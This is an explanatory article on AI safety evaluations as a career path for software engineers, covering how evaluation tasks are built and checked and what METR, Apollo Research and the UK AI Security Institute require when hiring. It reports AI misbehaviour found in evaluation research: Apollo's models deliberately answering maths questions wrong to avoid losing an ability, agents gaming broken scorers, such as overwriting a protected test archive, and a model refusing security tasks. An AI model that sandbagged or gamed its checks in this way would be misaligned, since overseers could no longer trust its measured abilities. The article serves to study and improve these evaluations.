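# AI safety evaluations as an entry route for software engineers and generalists

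## What is evaluation work, and who says engineers can enter it without machine learning credentials?

An AI safety evaluation, or eval, is a systematic measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and now write software, operate other programs and work through long assignments. An evaluator gives the model a set of problems, records what it does and scores the result. AI companies use the scores when deciding how to release a model, and lawmakers and the public use them to learn what models can do. Measuring a model does not make it safer. In Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues compare evals to testing in a pandemic, which decision-makers need even though it cures nobody.

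Several people who run evaluations or give career advice have said that software engineers can join this work without a degree or publications in machine learning. Their statements differ more than this summary suggests, and some of them were hiring at the time.

### What evaluators measure, and where they work

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, gave an example in July 2024 on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Her example tests whether a model can make another model run more efficiently, by as much as a top research engineer could in a day. Barnes distinguished this from an ordinary benchmark, which is usually a fixed set of questions. METR starts with a scenario in which AI causes serious harm, asks what a model would have to do for that to happen, and turns those activities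 into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. Each task needs a working computing environment and a scoring rule, so much of the job is building software.

A propensity evaluation, which Apollo Research calls an alignment evaluation, tests whether a model tends to do something when it has the chance. Hobbhahn described one to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in December 2025. Apollo's researchers gave models easy mathematics questions in an environment where the models could discover that a high score would lead the developers to remove their mathematical ability. Nobody told the models to care about keeping it, but they often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to, and then got, say, six out of ten questions wrong on purpose.

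That result also matters for capability testing, because a model that deliberately underperforms gets the same low score as a weak one. Barnes told 80,000 Hours in June 2025 that an evaluation that cannot distinguish between the two "is not really doing very much".

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that grew out of work Barnes began after leaving OpenAI in summer 2022. It has mostly measured dangerous capabilities, including the ability to do AI research. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn heads, focuses on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute does evaluations for the British government and maintains Inspect, a widely recommended software package for running them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also evaluate their own models.

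Conditions for newcomers differ among these employers. Barnes described company evaluators as always rushing to finish before a release, and government evaluators as subject to politics. METR can choose its own priorities, but it has fewer experts than a large company and offers less mentorship. New staff get a lot of responsibility early and have to grow into it.

### Who does what

Evaluation teams employ software engineers, research engineers and research scientists, so a remark about "engineers" may refer to either of the first two. Software engineers build the tools that the rest of the team uses. At Apollo, Hobbhahn said, these are mostly infrastructure for running tens of thousands of evaluations in parallel and tools for generating and analysing evaluations quickly. Research engineers build and run the experiments. Research scientists mainly choose the questions, design the experiments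 and interpret the results.

The boundary between research and engineering roles is loose. Apollo Research expects its research scientists to be competent research engineers too, and 80,000 Hours' *Software and tech skills* notes that many organisations don't clearly distinguish AI safety researchers from the engineers who work with them. METR advertised one job covering both research engineering and research science, and Barnes explained that candidates could have any mix of the two skills: "You just need the sum to be good enough."

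"Generalist" is more ambiguous. It can mean a programmer with broad skills, as in *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, a vacancy METR advertised when it was called ARC Evals. It can also mean someone in operations, recruitment or communications who may not program at all. Encouragement aimed at generalist programmers is therefore of very little use to a recruiter considering the field.

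The claim about engineers also raises three questions. The first is whether evaluation groups hire people without machine learning credentials, which a few job offers would settle. The second is whether those people's skills make evaluations better, which one would judge by looking at the evaluations. The third is whether they come to shape the research, which depends on who ends up choosing the research questions. The answers can differ, since an engineer could get the job and make every experiment more reliable without ever deciding what the team should measure.

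Credentials such as a degree or a paper are evidence that someone understands how models learn and why they behave as they do. An employer can ignore them and still test applicants for that understanding.

### The career advice

The claim that engineers can work on AI safety without machine learning credentials predates most evaluation teams. Benjamin Hilton published *Software engineering*, a career review for 80,000 Hours, in February 2022. In a summary of the review, he listed as a myth the idea that engineers need a machine learning background to work on AI safety. The review itself makes the milder claim that moving into such a job without explicit machine learning experience is easier than 80,000 Hours had previously thought. As a rough test, Hilton suggested that anyone who could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a bug in one, with a few weeks' work could probably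 apply right away to Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or the nonprofit Redwood Research.

This tests engineering skill and requires no diploma, but the code involves machine learning, so a person who passes has probably learned a fair amount about the subject along the way.

Hilton's argument for engineers was about cost and hardly involved evaluations. A single experiment on a very large model could cost millions of dollars, so someone who made experiments slightly more efficient would save a great deal. At the time, Barnes had not yet left OpenAI to start the work that became METR. The review is decent evidence that AI safety groups in general wanted engineers in 2022, but it applies to evaluation teams only by extension. Hilton also warned that probably only a small proportion of exceptional programmers would have a highly significant impact.

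80,000 Hours' current review, *AI safety technical research*, still says that a strong software engineer "could apply for empirical research contributor roles right now", even without a machine learning background, "although that helps". Contributors carry out research under another person's lead. The review also warns that many roles require good machine learning engineering skills, well beyond the basics, and that a shortage of managers makes jobs hard to get. It repeats the library test, now as the view of one hiring manager at Anthropic, and in one passage makes it harder by specifying that the engineer should be able to add a complex feature or fix a very serious bug. It also reports that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

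The advice has been fairly consistent that engineers don't need credentials, but much stricter about knowledge. Someone without a relevant degree can pass both tests, but will struggle with DeepMind's if they have never trained a model.

### Apollo's starter guide

Hobbhahn and colleagues argued in January 2024 that evaluations "do not require as much background knowledge as many other fields", so a beginner can contribute something useful very early.

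Apollo Research divides an evaluation project into conceptual work and execution, and a typical project goes back and forth between them. The conceptual work is deciding what property to measure, how to measure it and which experiment would give strong evidence. Execution is writing the code, running the evaluation on different models, going through the results and writing them up. Apollo argues that because the field was young, many straightforward questions had not yet been studied, so the conceptual work was often easy and progress came from finishing simple or moderately complex jobs quickly. This favoured people with broad skills who got things done. The argument describes the field in early 2024 and would weaken as the easy questions ran out.

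The guide's list of helpful skills is longer than the welcome might lead one to expect:

- Getting a model to do specific things. This covers prompting, and long hours of informal play with models to develop a feel for how they react. It also covers building scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps.
- Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Evaluators need it because somebody with bad intentions would probably fine-tune a model instead of merely prompting it. The guide mentions learning rates, optimisers and running jobs across several graphics processors.
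- Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It is useful for drawing out behaviour that takes many steps.
- Software engineering, for scaffolds, interfaces and databases.
- A scientific mindset, which means looking for other explanations of a result and designing experiments to rule them out. The authors think most people learn this by doing research under supervision, and that most people are much better scientists after a doctorate.

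Hobbhahn and colleagues insist that none of this is required, but their description of the engineering career path says that an evaluation engineer will "almost certainly" need prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding at some point. The two statements are consistent if the first is about starting the job and the second is about the years after. On that reading, the guide supports the claim that engineers can enter the field without deep machine learning knowledge, but not that they can stay without acquiring it.

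The authors also expected that as the field matures, its members would specialise, and specialised skills would become more important relative to general ones. They thought the most important safety evidence might come from a handful of experiments that address exactly the right question, after weeks or months of thought. They still recommended against specialising entirely in conceptual work, since hands-on experience would remain valuable. The guide's main encouragement for anyone hoping to shape the research is its observation that some people who start in engineering move towards research over time, but it gives no figures.

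### Two statements from METR

Barnes has spoken about METR's vacancies on two podcasts, eleven months apart, and the remarks look contradictory.

In July 2024 Barnes told AXRP that METR's bottleneck was machine learning research scientists and research engineers. METR was building tasks out of machine learning research, and "you need ML researchers to actually know what the tasks are", as well as to build and test them. METR can pay ordinary contractors to build and try out tasks that they can do, Barnes said, but when only top research engineers can do a task, every step requires people who are in short supply.

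In June 2025 Barnes turned the question on the interviewer from 80,000 Hours, asking why METR could find nobody for a senior software post: "Not even an ML engineer, just a software engineer or DevOps." (DevOps engineers look after servers and the systems that put code into use.)

The remarks describe different vacancies, so they don't show that METR had decided it could do without machine learning researchers. A software engineer keeps the experiments running, while a machine learning researcher knows what a realistic research problem looks like and whether a model's solution is any good. In June 2025 METR was short of both, and every technical vacancy Barnes listed was senior. Moments after the remark about software engineers, Barnes also listed the combined research engineer and research scientist job, calling it "just the normal senior ML role".

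An employer short of applicants also has a reason to sound welcoming. Barnes was speaking to a careers organisation's audience and closed by urging listeners to apply. Encouraging too many of them would do METR little harm, because it screens applicants later. It tells candidates to expect some mix of coding screens, take-home tests, interviews and a work trial of about two days. Barnes said METR had used some of its machine learning tasks to test people as well as models, but did not say which applicants had to take them.

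An unfilled vacancy also doesn't show that the bar is low. Barnes blamed the difficulty largely on competition. METR roughly matched the cash salaries at AI companies but could not offer shares, and the companies recruited far more aggressively. If that is right, AI companies also wanted the engineers METR was failing to get. The 2025 remark shows only that METR had at least one kind of technical job for which machine learning was not the entry requirement.

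### Hobbhahn in December 2025

Nearly two years after the starter guide, Hobbhahn was even more encouraging about newcomers, at least in scheming research. He told 80,000 Hours that someone could become "an expert basically" within a few months of full-time work. They could begin by reading the few papers that existed, whereas physics might require ten years of preparation.

The interviewer then asked about skills, remarking that the experiments looked almost like psychology and that he felt he could nearly contribute without a computer science background. Hobbhahn replied that a person can make some initial progress without much software engineering, "but very quickly you'll run into limitations". An evaluation takes more than a day of chatting with a model. The evaluator has to build an environment for the model to act in, run a hundred attempts at once and be able to change details of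 the set-up easily. The evaluator then reads the model's written reasoning, works out what confused it, makes adjustments and runs everything again. Hobbhahn described the work as "largely empirical software engineering plus research intuitions".

Hobbhahn's answer is good news for software engineers and fairly bad news for generalists who do not program. It does not mention machine learning theory. He says evaluations are cheap and people outside the AI companies can do them. Creating a model that schemes, in order to study it, may involve fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on an openly available model, which he considers somewhat harder technically. Training models not to scheme usually takes a great deal of computing power and access through an AI company. Changing models therefore seems to require deeper machine learning knowledge than testing them.

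Apollo's vacancies at the time were similar. Hobbhahn wanted fast, iterative empirical work from both research engineers and research scientists, with "maybe a little bit more conceptual understanding" or previous research experience for the scientists. He described the software engineer's job as making ten researchers faster. Apollo also wanted a "demonstrator engineer" with the technical and communication skills to turn findings into demonstrations for policymakers. These jobs had distinct requirements, which gives some support to the 2024 forecast. Specialisation had given software engineers their own post at Apollo, though one further from the choice of research questions than the scientist's.

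Hobbhahn led the writing of the starter guide and was recruiting for the same organisation in this interview, so his two statements should count as one source. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a post of advice for people entering the field, puts more weight on theory. It recommends Inspect to anyone who wants to build evaluations, but also warns that "it's hard to do technical work without understanding how deep learning works". (Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current language models.) The disagreement may be smaller in practice. Hobbhahn suggested that beginners start practical work quickly and join a training programme such as MATS or ARENA for one to six months, and the post praises ARENA's curriculum as a way to learn more about how language models work.

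## Which skills decide whether an evaluation is any good?

Whether engineers make evaluations better depends on what usually goes wrong with them, which is easiest to see by following one task from start to finish. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a good example, in which an agent (a language model together with its scaffold) has to install Windows XP on an emulated computer. Bercovich wrote the task for Terminal Bench, a public benchmark of programming and system administration. Terminal Bench isn't a safety evaluation, but its tasks have the same parts as METR's: instructions, a computing environment and a scorer, which is the code or procedure that determines whether the agent succeeded.

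### Building the task

Before anyone writes code, someone has to choose which ability to measure. METR's *Specification*, a page of guidance for outside contributors, recommends first writing down what the task tests, what resources the agent gets, which steps are hard, how long a person would need and how scoring will work. This takes knowledge of the subject and some imagination about unintended ways to pass or fail. A task can easily measure the wrong thing. In Bercovich's example, an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number, so the result reflects a formatting mistake rather than the ability the task was meant to test.

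The instructions for the Windows task are a few lines that give the name of the administrator account, the location of the virtual disk and the required final state of the machine, but no method. Bercovich complains that most people write tasks as they write prompts, with hints and emphasis to help the model succeed. The skill needed is plain technical writing, and the worst mistake is to leave out something the scorer checks for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a popular set of 500 real programming problems. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the instructions. An agent that fixes the problem but picks another name fails.

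Building the environment is ordinary systems engineering, but this one required a lot of it. Windows ran in an emulator inside a container on Linux, and installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes. Builders often forget a piece of software or leave the answers where the agent can read them. A fault can spoil the score and cause other problems too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model's attempts to cheat set off a security alert.

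Bercovich's scorer checks for twelve Windows files on the virtual disk, compares a screenshot with pictures of the login screen and searches for an account picture that exists only if the user set-up worked. Writing it took skill in software testing and a suspicious mind. Bad scorers require one method when another would do, or pass work that is wrong. METR's *Quality Assurance* suggests submitting an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best available one, and checking that each gets the expected score. Even a working scorer may miss a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

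After all this, Terminal Bench left the Windows task out of its first official version because it took too long to run.

### Trying it on people and models

An author who knows the answer is a poor judge of whether a task is fair, so METR asks for someone else to test it. The tester should have a few years' experience in the subject, no inside information and the same resources as the agent. This person finds the missing files and loopholes.

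METR also times skilled people on its tasks to measure how hard the tasks are. Each attempt is called a baseline, and the person making it is a baseliner. Collecting baselines is more like running a psychology experiment than programming, and it can go wrong in similar ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR's payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

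Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. With a poor set-up, they risk underestimating what the model can do. When METR (2026) moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, it found that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher with the old scaffold on the same tasks.

A score doesn't show why an agent failed, so someone has to read the transcripts, the logs of everything the agent wrote and did. In a case study from October 2025, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it refused, although the pass rate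 alone made it look weak.

The researchers first noticed the refusals by reading a sample of failures, and then wrote searches to count them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists other signs to look for, such as "command not found", which may point to a fault in the environment rather than the agent. Bercovich asks, "did they fail because it's hard, or did they fail because it's unfair?" Reading logs this way takes patience and some scripting.

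The last step is to report the result with its uncertainty, which requires statistics. But if the tasks are faulty, a margin of error can make the result seem more reliable than it is.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent can solve 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%, but five of the 50 have a broken scorer that accepts any submission. The agent can solve only one of those five, so it gets four undeserved passes and a reported score of 24 of 50, or 48%.

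Now suppose that six other tasks need a software package that nobody installed, and that the agent would have solved four of them. This fault alone would lower the score to 16 of 50, or 32%. With both faults, the errors cancel out and the reported score is 40%, which is correct even though eight of the 50 results are wrong. Nobody looking only at the total would notice.

A margin of error accounts only for chance in which tasks were included. For a score of 24 out of 50, the usual 95% interval runs from about 34% to 62%, which includes the true 40%. With 500 tasks and the same share of broken scorers, the interval would shrink to between about 44% and 52%, which excludes the true score. Evaluators could help catch broken scorers by looking at odd cases, such as easy tasks that the agent failed or hard ones that it passed suspiciously fast.

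### How often tasks are broken

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, surveyed 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards. They drew up a checklist from these benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience, then applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had scorers that did not reliably recognise success. All ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

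Some of the faults were remarkable:

- In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer service, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. The scorer checks that nothing has changed, so an agent that does nothing at all passes them, and beats an agent based on GPT-4o.
- SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the contents without the password. It could score 100% without solving anything.
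- KernelBench tested code for graphics processors with too little variety in its inputs, and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld relied on live websites. When these changed, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke, and one leading agent's score on that section came out 28 points too low.

The first two figures show what a lazy or dishonest agent could score, which may be far from what the models on the leaderboard gained. The other two are closer to real errors in published results.

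Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack websites. One type of attack makes a database pause and measures the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the command had run, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere that would be logged. Fixing this and another fault reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Finding the two faults required knowledge of databases, networks and security, but not of how models learn.

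Careful groups make such mistakes too. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its main suite and rewrote the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in total. For 13 more, it changed only its estimate of how long a person would take. The usual reasons for removing or rewriting a task were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and being easy to reward-hack, meaning that an agent could get the points without doing the work. People had completed every original task at least once, so a successful human attempt doesn't prove that a task is sound.

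OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem. In the 2026 audit, at least six engineers looked at each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model struggled with. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation.

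The second audit is decent evidence for the value of engineers. Experienced software engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. The engineers may have been stricter rather than more accurate. But expert engineers had also approved the flawed problems in 2024. Engineering experience seems to help only when someone sets aside time to look for flaws in each task, and AI agents now do part of that work.

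The faults matter more as models improve. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 98%. METR (2026) points out that measuring the longest tasks models can do with 99% reliability would then give a result of zero for every model.

### The hours behind a task suite

METR's HCAST is a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, drawn from 46 families of similar tasks. Each takes a person between a minute and 30 hours. Contractors made about 460 attempts, which produced 286 successful baselines. The baselines for HCAST, RE-Bench (a smaller set of research tasks) and 66 very short tasks took 2,529 hours in total, or about fifteen months of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent writing and repairing the tasks.

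Twenty-one HCAST tasks had no measured human completion time and relied on a researcher's estimate. The gap has grown as tasks have become longer. By January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had human baselines for only five of them. Much of this work suits a patient generalist programmer, or an operations person who can recruit and manage skilled contractors.

RE-Bench needs different people because its seven original tasks, built by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, are small pieces of machine learning research, each meant to fill an expert's working day. One asks for the best balance between a model's size and the length of its training, using only much smaller experiments. Another asks the agent to repair a language model with scrambled internal representations of words. The baseliners came from the same pool of contractors as HCAST's, professionals in software engineering,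 machine learning and cybersecurity. They had eight hours to score as high as they could, with no set target. The average result of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for models, so the mark is easier to reach if the baseliners are mediocre at machine learning.

### Where machine learning depth is needed

Writing research tasks like these is the clearest case, as Barnes said in 2024. Scoring them can be as hard as inventing them. One RE-Bench task forbids division and exponentiation, and Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes use the forbidden methods indirectly, in ways that no automatic check can detect. Somebody has to know the mathematics well enough to recognise them. A few such tasks can also change an evaluation's result a lot. When METR (2026) left out its public tasks, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about twelve hours to seven,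 almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were left out.

Elicitation by further training is another such skill. If a model refuses a task, as AISI's did, an evaluator can try different prompts or a better scaffold, and a good engineer can do both. If these fail, the evaluator may next try to train the refusals away. If the model still does badly, it may lack the ability, or the training may have used poor examples, stopped too early or damaged the ability it was meant to reveal. The evaluator has to be able to tell which of these happened before concluding that the model is safe.

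Propensity evaluations raise a similar difficulty, because the same behaviour can have several causes. In Apollo's mathematics experiment, models gave wrong answers when scoring well would mean losing their abilities. They might have done this to keep those abilities, but they might also have taken the document describing the consequences as a hint about what the user wanted, or imitated stories about AI from their training data. Evaluators can test some of these explanations by changing the document and rerunning the experiment, which requires good experimental design but little theory. Finding out whether a particular stage of training produced the behaviour requires deeper technical knowledge, because evaluators would have to compare versions of the model from different stages or train new ones.

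Some rival explanations are software faults. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This could indicate to the model that it was being tested, and might have changed how it behaved. An engineer who reads error messages carefully could find that fault without knowing anything about training.

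### Statistics and experimental design

Knowing how models learn does not make someone good at experiments, and neither does knowing how to build software. METR's best-known measurement shows how much can depend on statistics. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

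Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure also mistakenly penalized large values of β. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A missing package in an easy task lowers a model's pass rate but could raise its time horizon, the headline figure. METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6, its top model at the time, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% mark at a shorter task length.

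People from outside AI research can contribute here. Nguyen and Fithian, who work in Berkeley's statistics department, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They did not assume that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and their estimates better predicted results held back from the fitting. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take a human about two minutes and tasks that take thirty, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

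## What do METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute require when they hire?

Fixing a broken scorer takes software skills and patience, while inventing a good research task takes knowledge of machine learning. Job ads show which of these an employer wants applicants to have already, but not who gets hired or which requirements the employer would drop for an applicant it liked.

### The jobs

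Barnes told AXRP that in 2024 METR mostly wanted machine learning people, and *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists* (2024) sought staff with substantial experience of machine learning research. For a research engineer role at about the same time, METR asked for significant experience in Python "and/or" machine learning research engineering, so programmers who had never trained a model could qualify.

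METR divided the work into narrower roles in its later job notices. The *Senior Software Engineer* (2025) builds the platform on which researchers run evaluations. In March 2026 METR advertised for a cloud infrastructure engineer to look after the servers. Job boards also carried METR notices for two other roles that year. The *Task Development Engineer* is a remote contractor who writes new tasks and checks old ones. The *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* runs models on the tasks, checks the results and explains them to AI companies, regulators and the public.

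Apollo Research divides the work similarly. *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) advertises a job studying scheming and building tests for it. *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) advertises a job running a "campaign" about every two weeks, which puts an unreleased model through thousands of runs in hundreds of environments. *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)* (2025) advertises a job making the tools that both groups use.

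The UK AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* role involves working on Inspect and on systems for running evaluations at scale. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice (2026) covers two jobs on a team that studies whether evaluations stay reliable when models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning.

| Organisation | Role | Date | Software | Machine learning | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
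| METR | ML research engineer or scientist | 2024 | Not stated | Substantial research experience | Not stated |
| METR | Research engineer | c. 2024 | Significant Python, and/or the next column | ML research engineering; has used language models | Not stated |
| METR | Platform engineer | 2025 | Large, fast systems; Python | None | 7+, or equivalent expertise |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure engineer | March 2026 | Amazon's cloud, Linux, Python | None; knowledge of language models a bonus | 8+ |
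| METR | Task developer | 2026 | Complex codebases | Has built hard AI evaluations | "Several" |
| METR | Evaluation Execution | 2026 | Strong engineering and infrastructure | None; research taste a bonus | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Research scientist or engineer | Autumn 2025 | Strong engineering, Python | Research on scheming, control and evaluations | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations engineer | Nov 2025 | Strong engineering, Python | Experience using different models | Not stated |
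| Apollo Research | Backend engineer | Dec 2025 | Production-quality Python | None; evaluation experience a bonus | 5+ is one of several accepted proofs |
| AI Security Institute | Software engineer | Undated | Production-quality code, Python | None; running ML systems a bonus | Junior to staff level |
| AI Security Institute | Research engineer | June 2026 | Production-quality Python; systems for ML research | PyTorch; language models at scale | Range of levels |
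| AI Security Institute | Research scientist | June 2026 | Research code | ML experiments; research on language models | Range of levels |

(PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training models.)

### Experience instead of credentials

None of these job ads requires a degree, and five of the twelve jobs have no machine learning requirement. This is good evidence that evaluation groups want some engineers for their engineering skills. But most of the ads require experience instead of a degree, and some of that experience is hard to get.

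In its notice for *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo welcomes self-taught candidates and requires no formal background or industry experience, but it does require experience of empirical research related to scheming, evaluations and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to). Candidates must have designed and run experiments, and be able to test other explanations for what they found. The notice also lists a record of excellent scientific writing and "comprehensive experience" in steering language models, which can include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The research can be independent, so a programmer could do it without working at a laboratory or university, but would have to do it before applying.

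For its two infrastructure jobs, METR requires years of experience rather than a credential. It accepts "equivalent demonstrated expertise" in place of seven years for the platform job, but the cloud job requires at least eight years with cloud infrastructure, with no alternative listed. An experienced engineer could apply for either job without knowing anything about training models, while a recent graduate probably could not, even with a lot of that knowledge.

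The task developer notice fits less well with the claim that engineers can enter the field directly. METR asks for several years of software engineering and experience of building hard evaluations, with HCAST and SWE-bench Verified among its examples. A careful programmer could have found many of the faults in published benchmarks, which might suggest hiring careful programmers and teaching them the rest, but METR doesn't take that approach. Somebody from an ordinary software company would lack the evaluation experience. They could try to get it by contributing tasks to a public benchmark, as Bercovich did with Terminal Bench.

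Evaluation Execution fits the claim best. METR lists three required skills: software engineering, speed and high attention to detail, which includes being able to "spot bugs in transcripts". Understanding research ideas and knowing which analyses are worth running is only nice to have. The salary range, roughly $286,000 to $503,000, is the same as for METR's general research role, so METR doesn't treat this as a junior job. However, in March 2026 METR was using the general research notice mainly to recruit for the same team, and in that notice it does expect familiarity with how machine learning research succeeds and fails. METR may therefore care more about research experience than the list of three skills implies.

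The UK AI Security Institute is the most open of the three employers to people early in their careers. It invites software engineers "from junior through to senior or staff" and selects them on production code, Python, communication and teamwork, among other skills. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on level. The job notice also lists experience working with researchers at a top-three laboratory, which very few junior engineers have, as one of several possible strengths. A separate *Expression of Interest* from the institute's cyber and autonomous systems team also invites software engineers at all levels.

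In early 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's equivalent of the UK institute, advertised for a technical staff member to develop and run evaluations. Applicants needed a year of specialised experience in machine learning or software engineering, at a fairly senior federal grade or its equivalent, and could not use education to qualify. The same rule applied when CAISI advertised for someone to evaluate biological AI models, but there the specialised experience was in research, with "numerous relevant scientific publications" as an example. Papers written during a doctorate would therefore count towards that job, although the doctorate itself would not.

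### What the titles hide

Apollo Research's evaluations engineer and backend engineer both write Python, earn £100,000 to £200,000 and need no research record, but their daily work is quite different. The evaluations engineer's work is close to research. They search transcripts for unusual behaviour, run follow-up experiments and answer the AI company's questions about the findings, so Apollo asks for data analysis, clear writing and a good feel for how different models behave.

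The backend engineer works less directly with the evidence, so this is the easier of the two jobs for someone who has never looked closely at a model's output. Apollo Research requires production-quality Python, but applicants can show this in several ways. They may have led a successful software tool for a year, built a start-up's technology, maintained a popular open-source library, done well in a prestigious programming competition or worked professionally for five years.

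Job titles also change. Apollo later advertised work on its evaluation campaigns under the title *Research Scientist/Engineer*, describing the ideal candidate in almost the same words as before. An engineer who searched only for engineering titles would have missed the job.

The title "research engineer" is even less informative at the UK AI Security Institute. On the model transparency team, the engineer must have built systems for machine learning research and worked with language models at scale. The societal impacts team's *Research Engineer* needs to know enough machine learning to understand recent papers. The *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) mostly secures the cloud systems that researchers use. That job calls for a software engineer with an interest in security, and the institute cares more about ability and trajectory than "a long security CV". A practical understanding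 of AI is desirable but not required.

A job with an ordinary engineering title can also call for machine-learning skills. The AI Security Institute tells applicants for *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* that they don't need to be researchers, but it lists familiarity with PyTorch and the tools around language models among the skills. It adds that a successful candidate need not meet every criterion.

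### Selection by work test

To judge applicants without relying on credentials, METR uses coding screens, take-home tests and a two-day trial. Its *Careers* page says that it pays for the work tests and the trial, subject to visa and other restrictions. The trial used to be a bigger obstacle. A general invitation that METR first posted in January 2023 describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks, which few people with a job could manage.

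Apollo's hiring process consists of a screening call, a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, usually three one-hour interviews about the actual work, and a final interview with its leadership. In its engineering and research job notices, Apollo says it doesn't use LeetCode-style interviews, the abstract programming puzzles common at technology companies. It recommends preparing with Inspect, the open-source software its staff use, by building an evaluation of an agent or, for the evaluations engineer role, by running existing evaluations and comparing models.

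These tests come after someone has read the CV. Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* page says it looks for a record "that speaks louder than credentials", such as code shipped and systems owned. For research roles, it wants direct experience with topics like scheming or AI control. A talented programmer with nothing to show may never reach the take-home task. Apollo offers no internships where applicants could build such a record, and it gives no feedback on rejected CVs.

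The UK institute's research applicants can expect up to six stages, including a technical assessment and separate research and behavioural interviews. The process is rigorous partly because the institute got permission to hire a small number of specialists without the fair and open competition that the civil service normally requires. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute used multiple technical and behavioural interviews to reduce the risks of these exceptions. The government argued that the required AI and technical skills "could not be found across government". That argument concerned certain specialist roles, so it is consistent with the institute's invitation to junior software engineers, but it shows that the institute isn't recruiting only beginners.

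CAISI's notice for technical staff mentions no work test. It describes a review of a two-page résumé and supporting documents, along with four unscored essay questions. Excluding education from the qualifications may therefore help a self-taught applicant less than a test would, because the applicant has to demonstrate every qualification on the résumé.

### Paid baselining

METR's contract work for baseliners has the lowest formal barrier. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* notice, from around the start of 2025, says "it's fine if you don't have legible credentials" as long as the applicant can do challenging tasks well. METR judged applicants on a paid sample task that took between 15 minutes and eight hours.

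The work was remote and open to people anywhere in the world. It paid $100 an hour, plus bonuses based on the average time baseliners took. A person who succeeded earned an extra $50 for each hour of that average, and another $100 for each hour of it if they were also the fastest. For example, if baseliners averaged four hours and the fastest succeeded in three, that person would earn $300 for their time and $600 in bonuses. Baseliners could use the internet but not language models.

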